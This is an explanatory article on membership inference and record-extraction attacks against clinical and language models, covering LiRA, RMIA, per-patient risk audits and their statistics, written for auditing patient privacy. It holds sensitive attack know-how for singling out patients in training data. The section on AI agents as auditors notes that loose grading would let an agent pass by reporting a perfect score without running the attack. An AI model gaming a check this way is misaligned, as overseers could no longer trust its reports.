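LiRA takes a lot of compute because it requires training many reference models. Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 for their experiments on language models, and settled on 128 per attack because doubling that number improved AUROC by only 0.2%. The attacker also needs data similar to the target model's training data. Anyone with access to MIMIC-IV has this for a model trained on that database, but an outsider attacking a model trained on one hospital's private records would have to substitute patients from elsewhere.

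The Robust Membership Inference Attack, RMIA, tries to manage with fewer models by making more use of other patients. The attacker first divides the probability that the target model gives the record by the average probability from $R$ reference models:

$$\alpha(x)=\frac{p_\theta(x)}{\frac{1}{R}\sum_{\phi}p_\phi(x)}.$$

The attacker then computes the same ratio $\alpha(z)$ for a large set of other patients. The score is the share of them for whom $\alpha(x)/\alpha(z)$ is at least some constant $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is 1 and the invented patient's ratio is at least as high as those of 9,700 out of 10,000 others, her score is 0.97. Comparing her with other patients corrects for differences between the models that affect everyone's ratio. For instance, if the target is a better model than the reference, it gives most records a higher probability, so a high $\alpha$ on its own is weak evidence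 of membership. The attacker doesn't need to know whether the other patients were members.

Knolle and colleagues describe RMIA as needing only one or two reference models, while LiRA needs more than 100. But when Hayes and colleagues attacked a language model with 140 million parameters, LiRA did better with one or two reference models, RMIA did better with roughly four to sixteen, and LiRA did better again with more. With four, LiRA had an AUROC of 0.594 and RMIA 0.643; with 64, LiRA had 0.678 and RMIA 0.658. RMIA also needs a large comparison set to work at very low false-positive rates. With 10,000 other patients, its score moves in steps of 1/10,000, so an attacker cannot set a meaningful threshold for one false positive in a million.

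### Why attacks on large language models often score near chance

Researchers have tested membership inference attacks extensively on language models, where simple attacks on large pre-trained models usually do little better than guessing. This may be because the models retain little trace of most individual texts, since they train on an enormous amount of text and process most of it only once. The attacks may also be poor at detecting the traces that exist.

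Attacks with reference models showed that both explanations are partly right. Using LiRA on pre-trained models, Hayes and colleagues clearly beat guessing, but their AUROC never reached 0.7 under typical training conditions. Repeated passes again raised the AUROC, from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the tenth.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, separated the two explanations more directly. They used OLMo 2 1B, a language model with about a billion parameters whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, released its training data, checkpoints and data order. They prepared 7,814 pairs of documents matched for source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one from each pair to add to the training data. They then repeated the final 50-billion-token stage of training with the chosen documents swapped in. The institute's original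 model was trained on the same data in the same order except for these documents, so it was an almost perfect reference model.

These are the results for 4,832 pairs of previously unseen documents, with each chosen document added once:

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Loss | 0.519 |
| Min-K% | 0.527 |
| Log-probability minus that of the published model from before this stage | 0.603 |
| Log-probability minus that of a model trained on the same data in another order | 0.745 |
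| Log-probability minus that of the matching run | 0.767 |

Training had therefore left evidence that loss and Min-K% mostly missed. But even with the best reference, which no real attacker would have, the attack flagged only 3.8% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. Training on the new documents also changed the model's predictions for documents it never trained on, by amounts that varied from document to document. This variation was about as large as the average effect of membership, so it hid most individual members.

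The same scores worked much better on groups of patients than on individuals. Banaei and colleagues estimated that 13 matched pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on a collection of records. A hospital that suspects a company of training on its patients' records without permission might therefore be able to show it, even if nobody could show it for any one patient. The hospital would need comparable patients whose records the company never had.

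Near-chance results on language models are a poor guide to clinical models trained for many passes over the same data. Stibbe and colleagues trained their clinical model for hundreds of passes over its patients' records. When Banaei and colleagues inserted scientific papers repeatedly into a language model's training data, the share of members flagged at a 1% false-positive rate rose from 6% for one copy to 41% for four and 79% for eight. These figures are rough because each of the repeated groups had only about 100 pairs.

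Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset, also increases exposure. Ilić and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on encyclopaedia text for three passes and used the original GPT-2 as the reference. Their attack flagged 66.3% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 17.5% for the best earlier method. A hospital that fine-tunes a published clinical model on its own patients would create a similar situation, because an attacker could use the published version as the reference.

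### From token scores to one score per patient

A reference model gives the attacker one number per token, the difference in log-probability

$$\delta_t=\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})-\log p_{\text{ref}}(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

A patient may have hundreds of thousands of these differences, and the attacker has to turn them into a single score. A plain sum grows with the length of the record, so attackers usually take the mean. But a mean over 50 tokens is much noisier than one over 5,000, and a single threshold for everyone ignores this. Banaei and colleagues therefore also divided each mean by its standard error:

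$$z(x)=\frac{\bar\delta}{s_\delta/\sqrt{T_{\text{eff}}}}$$

Here $s_\delta$ is the standard deviation of the token differences and $T_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective number of tokens, which is usually smaller than the actual number because the differences for neighbouring tokens tend to be correlated. For example, twenty results from one blood sample provide less evidence than twenty independent results. Suppose two patients both have a mean difference of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If one has 400 effective tokens and the other has 10,000, their scores are 0.8 and 4 respectively.

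On OLMo 2, this change barely affected AUROC (from 0.767 to 0.778), but it raised the share of members flagged at a 1% false-positive rate from 3.8% to 8.8%. Most of the additional members flagged were long documents. A similar score for patients would probably flag those with long histories more often.

Longer text improves membership inference only up to a point. Banaei and colleagues tested scientific papers of at least 4,096 tokens. AUROC rose from 0.587 with the first 16 tokens to 0.726 with the first 4,096, and using the rest of each paper added almost nothing. Beyond that length, the noise in individual tokens has mostly averaged out, and the remaining variation is between whole documents.

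Ilić and colleagues used only the positions where the target model's top guess was wrong. They added up the positive differences and divided the total by the summed sizes of the negative ones. Where the target model guesses correctly, both models usually give the right token a high probability, so they differ little. In the five-token example, the whole difference comes from two tokens to which the target model still gave a low probability. The method may suit patient records, which contain many events that no model could be expected to guess, but Ilić and colleagues tested it only on text and program code.

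Many patients also have records longer than the model's window. The longest record in the training set of Stibbe and colleagues' model would have to be split into at least 109 pieces for the model to read it. *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders* (2026) argues that testing single windows of heart traces is neither realistic nor meaningful, because one person's windows are so alike. The test should determine whether the person, rather than a particular window, was in the training data.

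An attacker can average the scores of all a patient's pieces or use the highest score, since recognising any one piece reveals that the patient was in the data. Knolle and colleagues use the highest when they measure a patient's risk by that patient's most exposed record. An attacker who uses the highest score has to set the threshold on whole patients. If the threshold gave 1% false positives per piece, a non-member with 109 independent pieces would have a 67% chance of crossing it at least once. That chance would be lower if the pieces were similar, but still far above 1%.

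### The membership test on EHRMamba2

Tonekaboni and colleagues ran a Min-K%-style test on EHRMamba2. They gave the model 1,024 tokens of each patient's trajectory and averaged the log-probabilities of the least likely tokens. Across 10,000 samples from the training and test patients, training patients scored slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. They concluded that the model does not substantially reveal membership.

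This attack was weak because it relied on the Min-K% score. On OLMo 2, Min-K% reached an AUROC of 0.527 on the same documents for which a good reference model gave 0.767. A result near chance on EHRMamba2 is therefore compatible with a good deal of memorisation that Min-K% cannot detect. The sample was probably large enough, since Banaei and colleagues note that about 4,800 documents per group suffice to detect an AUROC of 0.52.

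*Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (Nemecek, Yun and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results on data from the same hospital. It tests three attacks on Llemr, a language model that answers questions about MIMIC-IV event sequences, using 10,000 question-and-answer pairs from the model's training data and 10,000 held-out pairs. The loss attack had an AUROC of 0.539, Min-K% about 0.51, and Min-K%++ at most 0.549.

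Tonekaboni and colleagues also give neither an AUROC nor a true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate for the membership test, so their result cannot rule out a few highly exposed patients. Knolle and colleagues found such patients in medical classifiers on which attacks performed close to chance on average. The EHRMamba2 audit used artificial data to confirm that two of its other tests could detect memorisation, but it did not do this for the membership test. The membership test may therefore have found nothing either because there was no memorisation or because it could not detect it.

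The test favoured the attacker in one respect by assuming they had 1,024 correct tokens from someone else's record, which few people could supply. That is about three times the length of the median patient's whole record in the ETHOS coding, although EHRMamba2 codes records differently.

Auditors could already run a stronger test by training a few dozen copies of EHRMamba2's public architecture on random halves of the MIMIC-IV patients and running LiRA on each patient. They could also repeat some patients' records many times in the training data to check that the attack detects at least those patients.

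### When members and non-members differ in other ways

An attack can also appear to succeed without detecting any memorisation if the members and non-members in the test differ in ways unrelated to training, such as when or where their data originated.

Many tests on language models used texts published before the end of training as members and later texts as non-members. Hayes and colleagues note that such studies reported AUROCs of around 0.8, while the same kinds of attack barely beat guessing in controlled tests. Banaei and colleagues cite work in which classifiers that never queried the model outperformed the published attacks on several of these datasets, because they could recognise newer texts.

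This mistake would be easy to make with MIMIC-IV, because its latest version adds patients from after 2019. An auditor who used them as non-members to test a model trained on version 2.2 could recognise many of them as non-members from a COVID-19 diagnosis, without querying the model.

Differences between hospitals cause the same problem. Knolle and colleagues attacked two published chest X-ray models, one trained on images from CheXpert and the other on images from MIMIC-CXR. Each model's training set supplied the non-members for the other. Using RMIA and a single public reference model trained on a third dataset, they reached AUROCs of 0.61 and 0.65. They note that these results can't be compared with tests that draw both groups from one dataset, but that a real attacker would face the same kind of mixture. That is a fair defence of the set-up as a simulation, but it remains unclear how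 much of the success came from recognising which dataset an image belonged to.

Reference models do not fully solve this. A model trained on Boston patients learns how doctors in Boston order tests, so it will probably predict all Boston patients' records better than a reference model trained elsewhere, including those of patients it never saw. Banaei and colleagues measured a similar effect with scientific papers. Adding papers to the training data raised the log-probability of other, unused papers by 0.042 per token on average, more than the 0.023 gained from training on a particular paper. When they compared 13 unused papers with non-members from an online question-and-answer forum, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials. Testing more papers would not have helped, because the error affects all of them in the same direction.

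The best protection is to randomly assign patients from the same source to training or a held-out group before training begins. If training has already begun, an auditor can try to separate the two groups using a model trained on neither. In one of Banaei and colleagues' comparisons, the members came from papers' source files and the non-members from PDFs. Using a model trained on neither group was enough to separate them with an AUROC of 0.84, so the researchers did not count the attack's success there as evidence of membership. Hospital records that passed through different conversion software could produce the same false result.

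### How often a positive result is right

Even a sound attack gives results that depend on who the attacker tests. If $\pi$ is the share of members among the candidates, the probability that a positive result is right is

$$\frac{\pi\cdot\text{TPR}}{\pi\cdot\text{TPR}+(1-\pi)\cdot\text{FPR}},$$

where TPR and FPR are the true- and false-positive rates. Take an attack that flags 5% of members and 1% of non-members, and apply it to 10,000 candidates:

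| Members among the candidates | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Positive results that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (one in two) | 250 | 50 | 83% |
| 1,000 (one in ten) | 50 | 90 | 36% |
| 100 (one in a hundred) | 5 | 99 | 5% |

Multiplying the odds of membership by TPR/FPR, which is 5 here, gives the same answers more quickly. With one member in ten, the odds go from 1:9 to 5:9. A LiRA ratio can be used the same way if its two distributions are accurate. The ratio of 15 in the earlier example would raise a probability of 1% to only about 13%.

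If one candidate in a hundred is a member and an attack flags 5% of members, then for 90% of its flags to be correct, it can wrongly flag no more than about one non-member in 18,000. Verifying such a low rate takes a large comparison group. At that rate, even the 57,098 patients whom Stibbe and colleagues held out would be expected to produce only about three false positives.

A high starting probability makes a positive result more reliable but often less informative. Stibbe and colleagues trained on 80% of the patients in their dataset. An attacker who knew that someone was in that dataset would start at 80%, and a positive result from the attack in the table would raise this to 95%. With a model from an HIV clinic, where membership reveals a diagnosis, the attacker would usually start from a much lower probability.

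### AI agents as auditors

Running these tests takes programming and statistical skills that many hospitals lack. Eniolade (2026), in *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, tested whether AI agents could run them. Each agent received a trained clinical model, a patient dataset and written instructions with pseudocode. Using at most 40 commands, it had to program four security tests (including a membership attack), combine the results into a single score and write a report.

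Each agent attempted six versions of the task, three times each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each succeeded in all 18 runs, and GPT-4o succeeded in 11. In five of its failures, GPT-4o stopped without submitting a report. In another it submitted an empty file, and in the last it combined correct results using the wrong arithmetic. The 54 runs cost about $47 in total.

For the membership attack, the agent trained four "shadow" models on overlapping halves of a dataset, much like the reference models in LiRA. It then trained a classifier to distinguish these models' outputs on their own training records from their outputs on other records, and applied the classifier to the target model. Eniolade converted the attack's accuracy into a resistance score, where 1.0 means the attack did no better than guessing.

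The correct resistance scores for the six versions ranged from 0.965 to 1.000, and the grading accepted any answer within 0.10. So an agent could have passed this part by reporting 1.0 without running the attack, or after running one that didn't work. The successful runs show that agents can follow a detailed audit specification and finish the report, but they are weak evidence that agents can detect leaked membership. A better test would include a model that had clearly memorised some of its training patients.

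The target models were also much simpler than clinical foundation models. The MIMIC-IV versions predicted death in intensive care from eight values, such as heart rate and age, and none of the models handled sequences of events. The agents also didn't have to choose an attack, because the pseudocode specified it. Someone auditing a model like ETHOS would have to choose one, train suitable reference models and find a fair comparison group.

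## Differences in risk between patients

An attack that barely beats guessing across a whole dataset can still succeed almost every time against particular patients. Auditors usually train one target model, attack every record and report a single AUROC, which cannot reveal whether such patients exist. In an audit that appeared in *Nature* in June 2026, Knolle and colleagues instead attacked each record many times, with a different target model each time. They used seven medical datasets:

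| Dataset | Records | Patients | What the models predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 224,313 chest X-rays | 64,539 | 14 chest conditions |
| MIMIC-CXR | 377,110 chest X-rays | 65,379 | 14 chest conditions |
| EMBED | 360,159 mammograms | 19,429 | Breast density |
| FairVision | 28,542 retinal images | 28,542 | Eye disease |
| Fitzpatrick 17k | 16,523 skin photographs | Unknown | Benign, malignant or not a tumour |
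| PTB-XL | 21,799 heart traces | 18,869 | Heart conditions |
| MIMIC-IV-ED | 418,007 emergency visits | 201,213 | Admission to hospital |

The main models were small, with about 1.5 million parameters each. To limit overfitting, the researchers kept the version of each model that did best on new data.

### An AUROC for each record

For every dataset, Knolle and colleagues trained 200 models on random halves of the patients, so each patient's records were in the training data of 100 models and absent from that of the other 100. The attacker's evidence is the confidence $p$ that a model gives to a record's correct label. The researchers converted each confidence to $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ because it follows a bell curve more closely than $p$ does.

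Each record then has two bell curves. The models that trained on it have mean $\mu_{\text{in}}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{in}}$, and the others have $\mu_{\text{out}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{out}}$. The record's AUROC is the chance that a random value from the first curve is higher than a random value from the second. The difference between two such values also follows a bell curve, with mean $\mu_{\text{in}}-\mu_{\text{out}}$ and variance $\sigma_{\text{in}}^2+\sigma_{\text{out}}^2$, so

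$$\text{AUROC}(x)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_{\text{in}}-\mu_{\text{out}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{in}}^2+\sigma_{\text{out}}^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$.

Suppose both standard deviations are 0.6. If the means are 2 apart, the fraction is $2/\sqrt{0.72}=2.36$ and the AUROC is about 0.99. This would happen if models were typically 50% confident without the record and 88% confident with it. If the means are only 0.1 apart (50% and 52.5% confidence), the fraction is 0.12 and the AUROC is about 0.55. At a threshold with 1% false positives, the attack would recognise 84% of the models trained on the record in the first case, but only 1.5% in the second.

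Attacking a single target model does not reliably show which patients are exposed. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, found that the records LiRA flags at very low false-positive rates vary greatly between training runs, although its ranking of records is more stable. Averaging over 200 models removes most of this instability. With 100 models trained on a record and 100 trained without it, the standard error of that record's AUROC is about 0.04 if the true value is 0.5.

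Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, applied the same method to chest X-rays, then repeated the calculation with randomly assigned membership labels to see how high scores can go by chance. With random labels, 99% of patients scored below about 0.61, so chance cannot explain scores above 0.9.

Knolle and colleagues score each patient by their most exposed record. This raises the scores of people with many records, partly because the highest of twenty noisy estimates tends to be higher than the highest of two. In Askari and Golnari's audit, the number of images alone accounted for 19% to 33% of the variation in patients' risk. When they scored patients by their average record or by one record picked at random, the figure fell to 4% or less, except for one type of classifier, where it stayed above 10%. A patient's highest score may therefore overstate the risk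 from an attacker who has only one of their records.

### Why the average hides exposed patients

In all seven datasets, Knolle and colleagues found a small group of patients on whom the attack worked very well, in some cases almost perfectly. Yet the attack's AUROC over all records together was close to 0.5.

Simple arithmetic shows how this happens. Suppose 1% of patients have an AUROC of 0.99 and everyone else has 0.5. The average is

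$$0.01\times 0.99+0.99\times 0.5\approx 0.505.$$

An attack scored over the whole dataset compares members with other people rather than with themselves, so its figure would differ slightly, but it would still be only about 0.51. Two audits of the same model can therefore both be correct when one finds near-chance success on average and the other finds a few highly exposed patients.

Reporting the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate helps, but it can still make the risk to exposed patients look small. If about 1% of members are exposed, an attack could flag nearly all of them at a false-positive rate of 0.1% and still have a true-positive rate of only about 1%. Knolle and colleagues found that overall results understated the risk to individuals even at a false-positive rate of 0.01%.

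Two models with similar average attack success can expose different numbers of patients, even when that average is well above chance. Two of Askari and Golnari's classifiers had almost the same overall attack AUROC on CheXpert (0.694 and 0.698), but 1.4% of patients had an AUROC of at least 0.9 in the first, compared with 2.9% in the second.

### Larger models and longer training

Knolle and colleagues also trained larger models on the skin photographs and counted the images with an AUROC of at least 0.95. At an AUROC of 0.95, if the two bell curves are equally wide, a threshold with 1% false positives would correctly identify half of the models trained on the image.

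| Model | Image size in pixels | Share of images at 0.95 or above |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 64 × 64 | None |
| Larger convolutional network | 64 × 64 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Vision transformer | 64 × 64 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Vision transformer | 128 × 128 | 1 in 10 |

The larger models were also much better at diagnosis. The number of parameters cannot explain the whole increase. The last two rows use the same type of transformer, and the hundredfold jump between them coincided with a change to sharper images. The transformer in the last row was also pre-trained on more than 14 million ordinary photographs. The researchers trained every model with settings tuned for the smallest one.

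The skin dataset has no patient identifiers, so the audit treats each image as a separate person. This probably understates the risk to anyone who contributed several photographs. Sampling individual records also understated risk in the researchers' early experiments.

On CheXpert, exposure was lower overall but also rose with model size. The transformers were less accurate than the convolutional networks on this dataset, so the extra exposure came with no clinical benefit.

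Knolle and colleagues conclude that some trade-off between privacy and accuracy is inevitable, particularly for rare diseases. They base this partly on Feldman's argument that an accurate model has to memorise some unusual cases. Askari and Golnari's results suggest that developers can nevertheless avoid much of the exposure. They trained small classifiers on embeddings from RAD-DINO, a foundation model for chest X-rays, without changing RAD-DINO itself. The attacks targeted the patients used to train the classifier. These are the results on CheXpert:

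| Classifier | Accuracy on new patients (AUROC) | Overall attack AUROC | Patients at 0.9 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.779 | 0.694 | 1.4% |
| Neural network, 5 passes over the data | 0.770 | 0.694 | 2.9% |
| Neural network, 30 passes | 0.770 | 0.907 | 59.3% |

Twenty-five more passes exposed more than half of the patients and did not make the classifier any more accurate. RAD-DINO's pre-training data included CheXpert, which makes these results hard to generalise, but the overall attack AUROC also rose on a second X-ray dataset, from 0.693 to 0.808, with almost no gain in accuracy. With embeddings from another foundation model, BiomedCLIP, stopping early lowered accuracy by about 0.02 on the second dataset. These accuracy figures are averages over 14 or 15 labels, so they may not show a loss on very rare conditions, where we would expect one from Feldman's argument.

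### Which patients are most exposed

Knolle and colleagues compared the 1% of records with the highest AUROCs to the whole dataset to see whether some groups face more risk than others. In MIMIC-IV-ED, the share of these records from patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, was 126% higher than their share of the whole dataset. It was 31% higher for Black patients and 18% higher for patients with cancer.

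A record from a Medicaid patient had a 2.26% chance of being in the top 1%, compared with 1.31% for a Black patient and 1.18% for a cancer patient. The comparison takes one characteristic at a time, so it doesn't separate the effect of insurance from that of, say, age or illness.

Some differences in the mammogram data were much larger. Images with findings suspicious for cancer were almost 13 times as common among the most exposed records as in the whole dataset, even though the models were trained only on breast density labels. Images of extremely dense breasts were more than eight times as common. Both kinds of image are rare in the data. Across all the datasets, small groups tended to be over-represented among the most exposed records, but the correlation between group size and over-representation was only weak to moderate.

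A plausible explanation is that a model relies more on each record from a small group because it has fewer similar patients to learn from. Another possibility is that the model's embedding encodes a patient's race or sex, which makes the patient easier to single out. Askari and Golnari tested this second idea by measuring how easily a simple classifier could predict each patient's sex, race and age group from the embedding. They found no meaningful link between how easily these could be predicted and the patient's exposure in any of 72 comparisons on CheXpert.

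Removing most of the demographic information that a linear classifier could use barely changed the attack AUROC for the most exposed RAD-DINO classifier (0.907 before, 0.913 after). The removal was incomplete, since a more flexible classifier could still recognise sex almost perfectly. Even so, the result suggests that developers cannot fix unequal privacy risk simply by removing demographic information.

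Being medically unusual was a better predictor of risk. Patients with many findings, rare findings or embeddings unlike anyone else's were more exposed. But when Askari and Golnari scored patients by their average record or a random one, all the characteristics they measured explained only 7% to 30% of the variation in risk. A hospital therefore could not reliably identify its exposed patients by reading their records, and would have to run the attack.

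### How realistic the attacks are

Most of these results assume that the attacker has the complete record. Knolle and colleagues also tested attackers who know less. In one test, they kept 20 of the 64 values in the full MIMIC-IV-ED record, including age, sex, vital signs on arrival and common complaints such as chest pain, and set the rest to zero. For the heart traces, they kept one of the twelve leads, which record the heart from different angles. The attack generally became weaker, but some patients still had high AUROCs.

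The researchers think an attacker could realistically obtain the 20 values. That seems doubtful for the invented patient's former employer, who might know her age and that she had chest pain, but would be unlikely to know her oxygen saturation when she reached the emergency department. Someone with access to a triage note would have most of the values.

The attack on two published chest X-ray models described earlier needed no new training or specialised hardware. For each record, it used the target model's outputs on 500 other X-rays for comparison. But its AUROCs of 0.61 and 0.65 are overall figures, and differences between the hospitals' images may have inflated them. Finding the patients most exposed by the published models would require retraining similar models many times, each time on a known half of the data.

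*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) argues that membership attacks are a weak threat in practice. None of the 13 attacks on classifiers it reviews was both reliable and practical to run against an accurate model with little overfitting. It counts an attack as reliable only if at least 95% of its positive results are correct when one candidate in ten was in the training data.

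An attack can fail this test on most patients and still pass it on a few. In the earlier example, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack has a true-positive rate of about 60% for the record with an AUROC of 0.99, so a positive result would be right about 98% of the time. For the record with an AUROC of 0.55, a positive result would be right only about 16% of the time. These figures assume that the bell curves are accurate far into their tails, and 100 models per group are too few to check this.

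Jebreel and colleagues class any attack that needs two or more extra models as computationally demanding. Training hundreds of copies of a large foundation model would be beyond most attackers. But Knolle and colleagues estimate that their entire audit would take about 900 hours on one graphics processor, so a determined attacker could attack small medical classifiers.

Jebreel and colleagues also argue that unless the training data cover a whole population, an attacker can rarely be sure that a matching record belongs to the target, because someone outside the data might share the same details. This uncertainty gives good protection to a record with a few common values, but much less to a long medical history, which may be unique to one person.

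Knolle and colleagues accept that membership in a disease-specific dataset can be harmful in itself, and give the example of a model that uses routine blood tests to predict whether immunotherapy will work against a patient's cancer. In the Technical University of Munich's news release *Attackers can extract information about individual patients from AI models* (2026), Knolle imagines an insurer using membership in such a dataset to charge a former cancer patient more, without the patient ever learning why.

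### Recognising a patient from a later record

An attacker may not have any of the records that the model trained on. For example, the former employer might have found a document about the invented patient's latest hospital visit, while the model trained only on records of earlier visits.

The September 2026 study by Knolle and colleagues, which trained models on patients' earlier records and tested them on later ones, bears on this case. They call the resulting change in predictions memorisation bias. These are the results for MIMIC-IV-ED, including the rates for training records given earlier:

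| Type of model | Training records with a detectable change | Later records with a detectable change | Largest change on a later record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 93.5% | 2.25% | 16.7 percentage points |
| Neural network | 3.6% | 0.12% | 10.2 percentage points |
| Logistic regression | 0.8% | 0.04% | 1.2 percentage points |

With 65,402 later records, these rates correspond to 1,469, 83 and 25 records. The random forest memorised much more than the neural network but was no more accurate on new patients.

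The effect became rarer and weaker with time. However, in a database of more than 10 million heart traces going back to the 1980s, the researchers still detected changes in predictions for some traces recorded more than 25 years after the patient's last training record. Few patients have such a long follow-up, so the estimates for long gaps are based on comparatively little data.

When a model has trained on a patient's records, its predictions for that patient shift towards their earlier state of health. If those records all show a normal heart rhythm and the patient returns after a heart attack, the model may give the heart attack a lower probability than a model that did not train on them. When later records showed a detectable change, the models missed more new conditions in patients they had trained on. Training on a patient's records improved predictions when the patient's health had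 not changed.

This can harm patients even without an attacker. The increase in missed diagnoses was modest, even though the researchers split the records in a way that produced more new conditions than usual. But hospitals often use models on the same population that supplied the training data. Knolle and colleagues point to Germany's breast screening programme, whose AI model was trained on 1.2 million mammograms from the population it screens. De-identification makes the problem harder to avoid because the hospital cannot easily tell which returning patients were in the training data.

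A later record can give an attacker evidence of membership, but usually much less than a training record does. The percentages in the table overstate how many patients an attacker could recognise, because Knolle and colleagues compared two groups of 100 models, whereas an attacker has one target model. If the outputs of the two groups differed by half a standard deviation, an ordinary statistical test would easily detect the difference (with a p-value of about 0.0005), but an attack on a single model would have an AUROC of only 0.64.

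Membership attacks usually look for unusually high confidence in the correct answer, but when a patient has a new condition, memorising their earlier records makes the model less confident. An attacker without those records cannot train reference models on them to find out whether to expect confidence to rise or fall. The best available test would be to check whether the target model's confidence is unusually high or low for a model that never trained on the patient.

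*Privacy Risks in Time Series Forecasting* (2025) distinguishes membership inference attackers who have some of a person's training records from those who have only other data of the same kind. In *Range Membership Inference Attacks*, Tao and Shokri (2024) proposed testing whether the model trained on anything within a chosen range of similar data, rather than on one exact record.

A membership inference attack can flag a record that was not in the training data because a similar one was. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, fine-tuned a language model on news articles, some of which existed in several slightly different versions. LiRA, set for 1% false positives, flagged 99.7% of articles that were absent from the training data but had a near-duplicate in it. In a copyright dispute, these would be false accusations about the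 exact article, but if the two versions were records of the same patient, the attacker would correctly learn that the patient was in the data.

Shared wording affected the results much more than shared meaning. A simpler test based on loss, set to a 5% false positive rate, flagged 88% of articles that were not in the training data but had near-duplicates there. It flagged only 10% when the related version had the same meaning but different wording.

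For patient event sequences, this suggests that a patient's risk depends heavily on how many codes repeat from one visit to the next. A patient with kidney failure may have almost the same diagnoses, drugs and blood tests at every admission, while someone with a broken wrist and then pneumonia may have few codes in common between visits. An attacker with the patient's complete, up-to-date history has an advantage, because that history contains the events the model trained on. But Liu and colleagues did not test medical records, and many codes that repeat for one patient also appear in the records of others with the same disease.

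### What the results mean for event-sequence models

The models in both of Knolle and colleagues' studies are classifiers, mostly of images or heart traces, and none generates patient event sequences. The closest match is MIMIC-IV-ED, which comes from the same hospital as MIMIC-IV, but the models trained on it receive each visit as a fixed list of values and predict only a few outcomes.

A model that predicts the next event gives a probability for every token in a patient's record, so an attacker has many more numbers to compare than with a classifier, which could expose more patients. However, a foundation model may train on far more people than the half-datasets in these audits, which would reduce each patient's influence on the model.

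A high AUROC also doesn't mean that an attacker could extract the record. Knolle and colleagues leave open whether the patients most exposed to membership inference are also most exposed to other attacks.

They expect their method to work on generative models with little or no modification, but it would take much more computation. To audit a model like the one Stibbe and colleagues built, researchers would have to repeat a long training run about 200 times or find an approximation that takes less computation. Knolle plans to study generative healthcare models next, according to Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*.

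## Reconstructing a record from part of a patient's history

Extraction requires only part of a patient's record, unlike a membership attack, which requires the suspected record itself. Suppose the former employer has the discharge papers from the invented patient's first hospital stay and wants to know what happened to her afterwards. The employer can convert the papers into tokens, enter them as a prompt and use the model to generate the rest of the record.

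An auditor tests this attack on records that are certainly in the training data:

1. Split a training patient's record into an opening (the prefix) and the stretch that follows (the suffix).
2. Give the model the prefix.
3. Let it generate as many tokens as the suffix contains.
4. Compare the generated tokens with the suffix.

The prefix might be only the patient's age, or several hundred tokens. The program can draw tokens at random as before (sampling), or always take the most probable next token (greedy decoding), which always gives the same continuation for a given prompt. The comparison can require an exact match, calculate the share of correct tokens, or measure how far apart the two sequences are.

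### Why a correct continuation proves little

Illness and care follow patterns, so a model can often continue a record correctly without having seen it in training, for example by predicting metformin after a high glucose reading. Laboratory tests come in standard panels, so one test helps predict the others. Once ETHOS has generated the first token of a drug code, only a few tokens can sensibly follow.

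Patients' records are repetitive. *Context Clues* (Wornow, Bedi and colleagues, 2024) studied records from an academic medical centre in which the average patient had 1,364 events but only 237 different ones. Short runs of events recurred within a record more often than runs of words recur within a Wikipedia article, partly because hospitals copy diagnoses from one visit to the next for billing. A model can therefore get many tokens right by repeating codes from the prompt.

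The auditor has to run the same test on held-out patients to find out how much of a model's success is ordinary prediction. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison for text in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*. They gave OLMo 2 32B, a larger version of the OLMo 2 model described earlier, 50 tokens from each of 5,000 Wikipedia passages in its training data. With greedy decoding, it reproduced the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.54% of the passages. The false-positive rate, calibrated on 5,000 passages from after the training cutoff, was 1.84%, about a quarter as high. For 50-token suffixes, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%. A long match is therefore rarer but much better evidence of memorisation. A match of a given length is probably weaker evidence in a patient record than in prose, because the vocabulary is smaller and more of the sequence is routine.

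An auditor trying to recover a diagnosis needs to compare four groups: training patients with and without the diagnosis, and other patients with and without it. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2026) used this design to test a model of clinical notes, with 100 patients in each group. If the model is better at distinguishing patients with the diagnosis from those without it among training patients than among other patients, the difference is probably due to training on those patients' records.

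Held-out patients can also provide a threshold for judging one patient's result. Suppose the auditor scores each record by the probability that the model gives to its true suffix. With $N$ held-out patients, Cooper and colleagues' test calculates

$$\hat p=\frac{1+\text{number of held-out patients scoring at least as high}}{N+1}.$$

If 4 of 9,999 held-out patients score at least as high as the invented patient, $\hat p$ is 5/10,000, or 0.0005. That would be surprising if her record was not in the training data. A large $\hat p$ doesn't rule out memorisation, since the model may have stored her record in a way that this prompt does not bring out.

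### The exact probability of a continuation

Someone with the weights and the true record can calculate how likely the true suffix was, without sampling. They run the record through the model once and multiply the probabilities of the suffix's tokens:

$$q=\prod_{t=a+1}^{a+T}p_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

where the prefix has $a$ tokens and the suffix has $T$. This is mainly a tool for auditors, because an attacker trying to discover the suffix doesn't have it. It tells the auditor what such an attacker would be up against.

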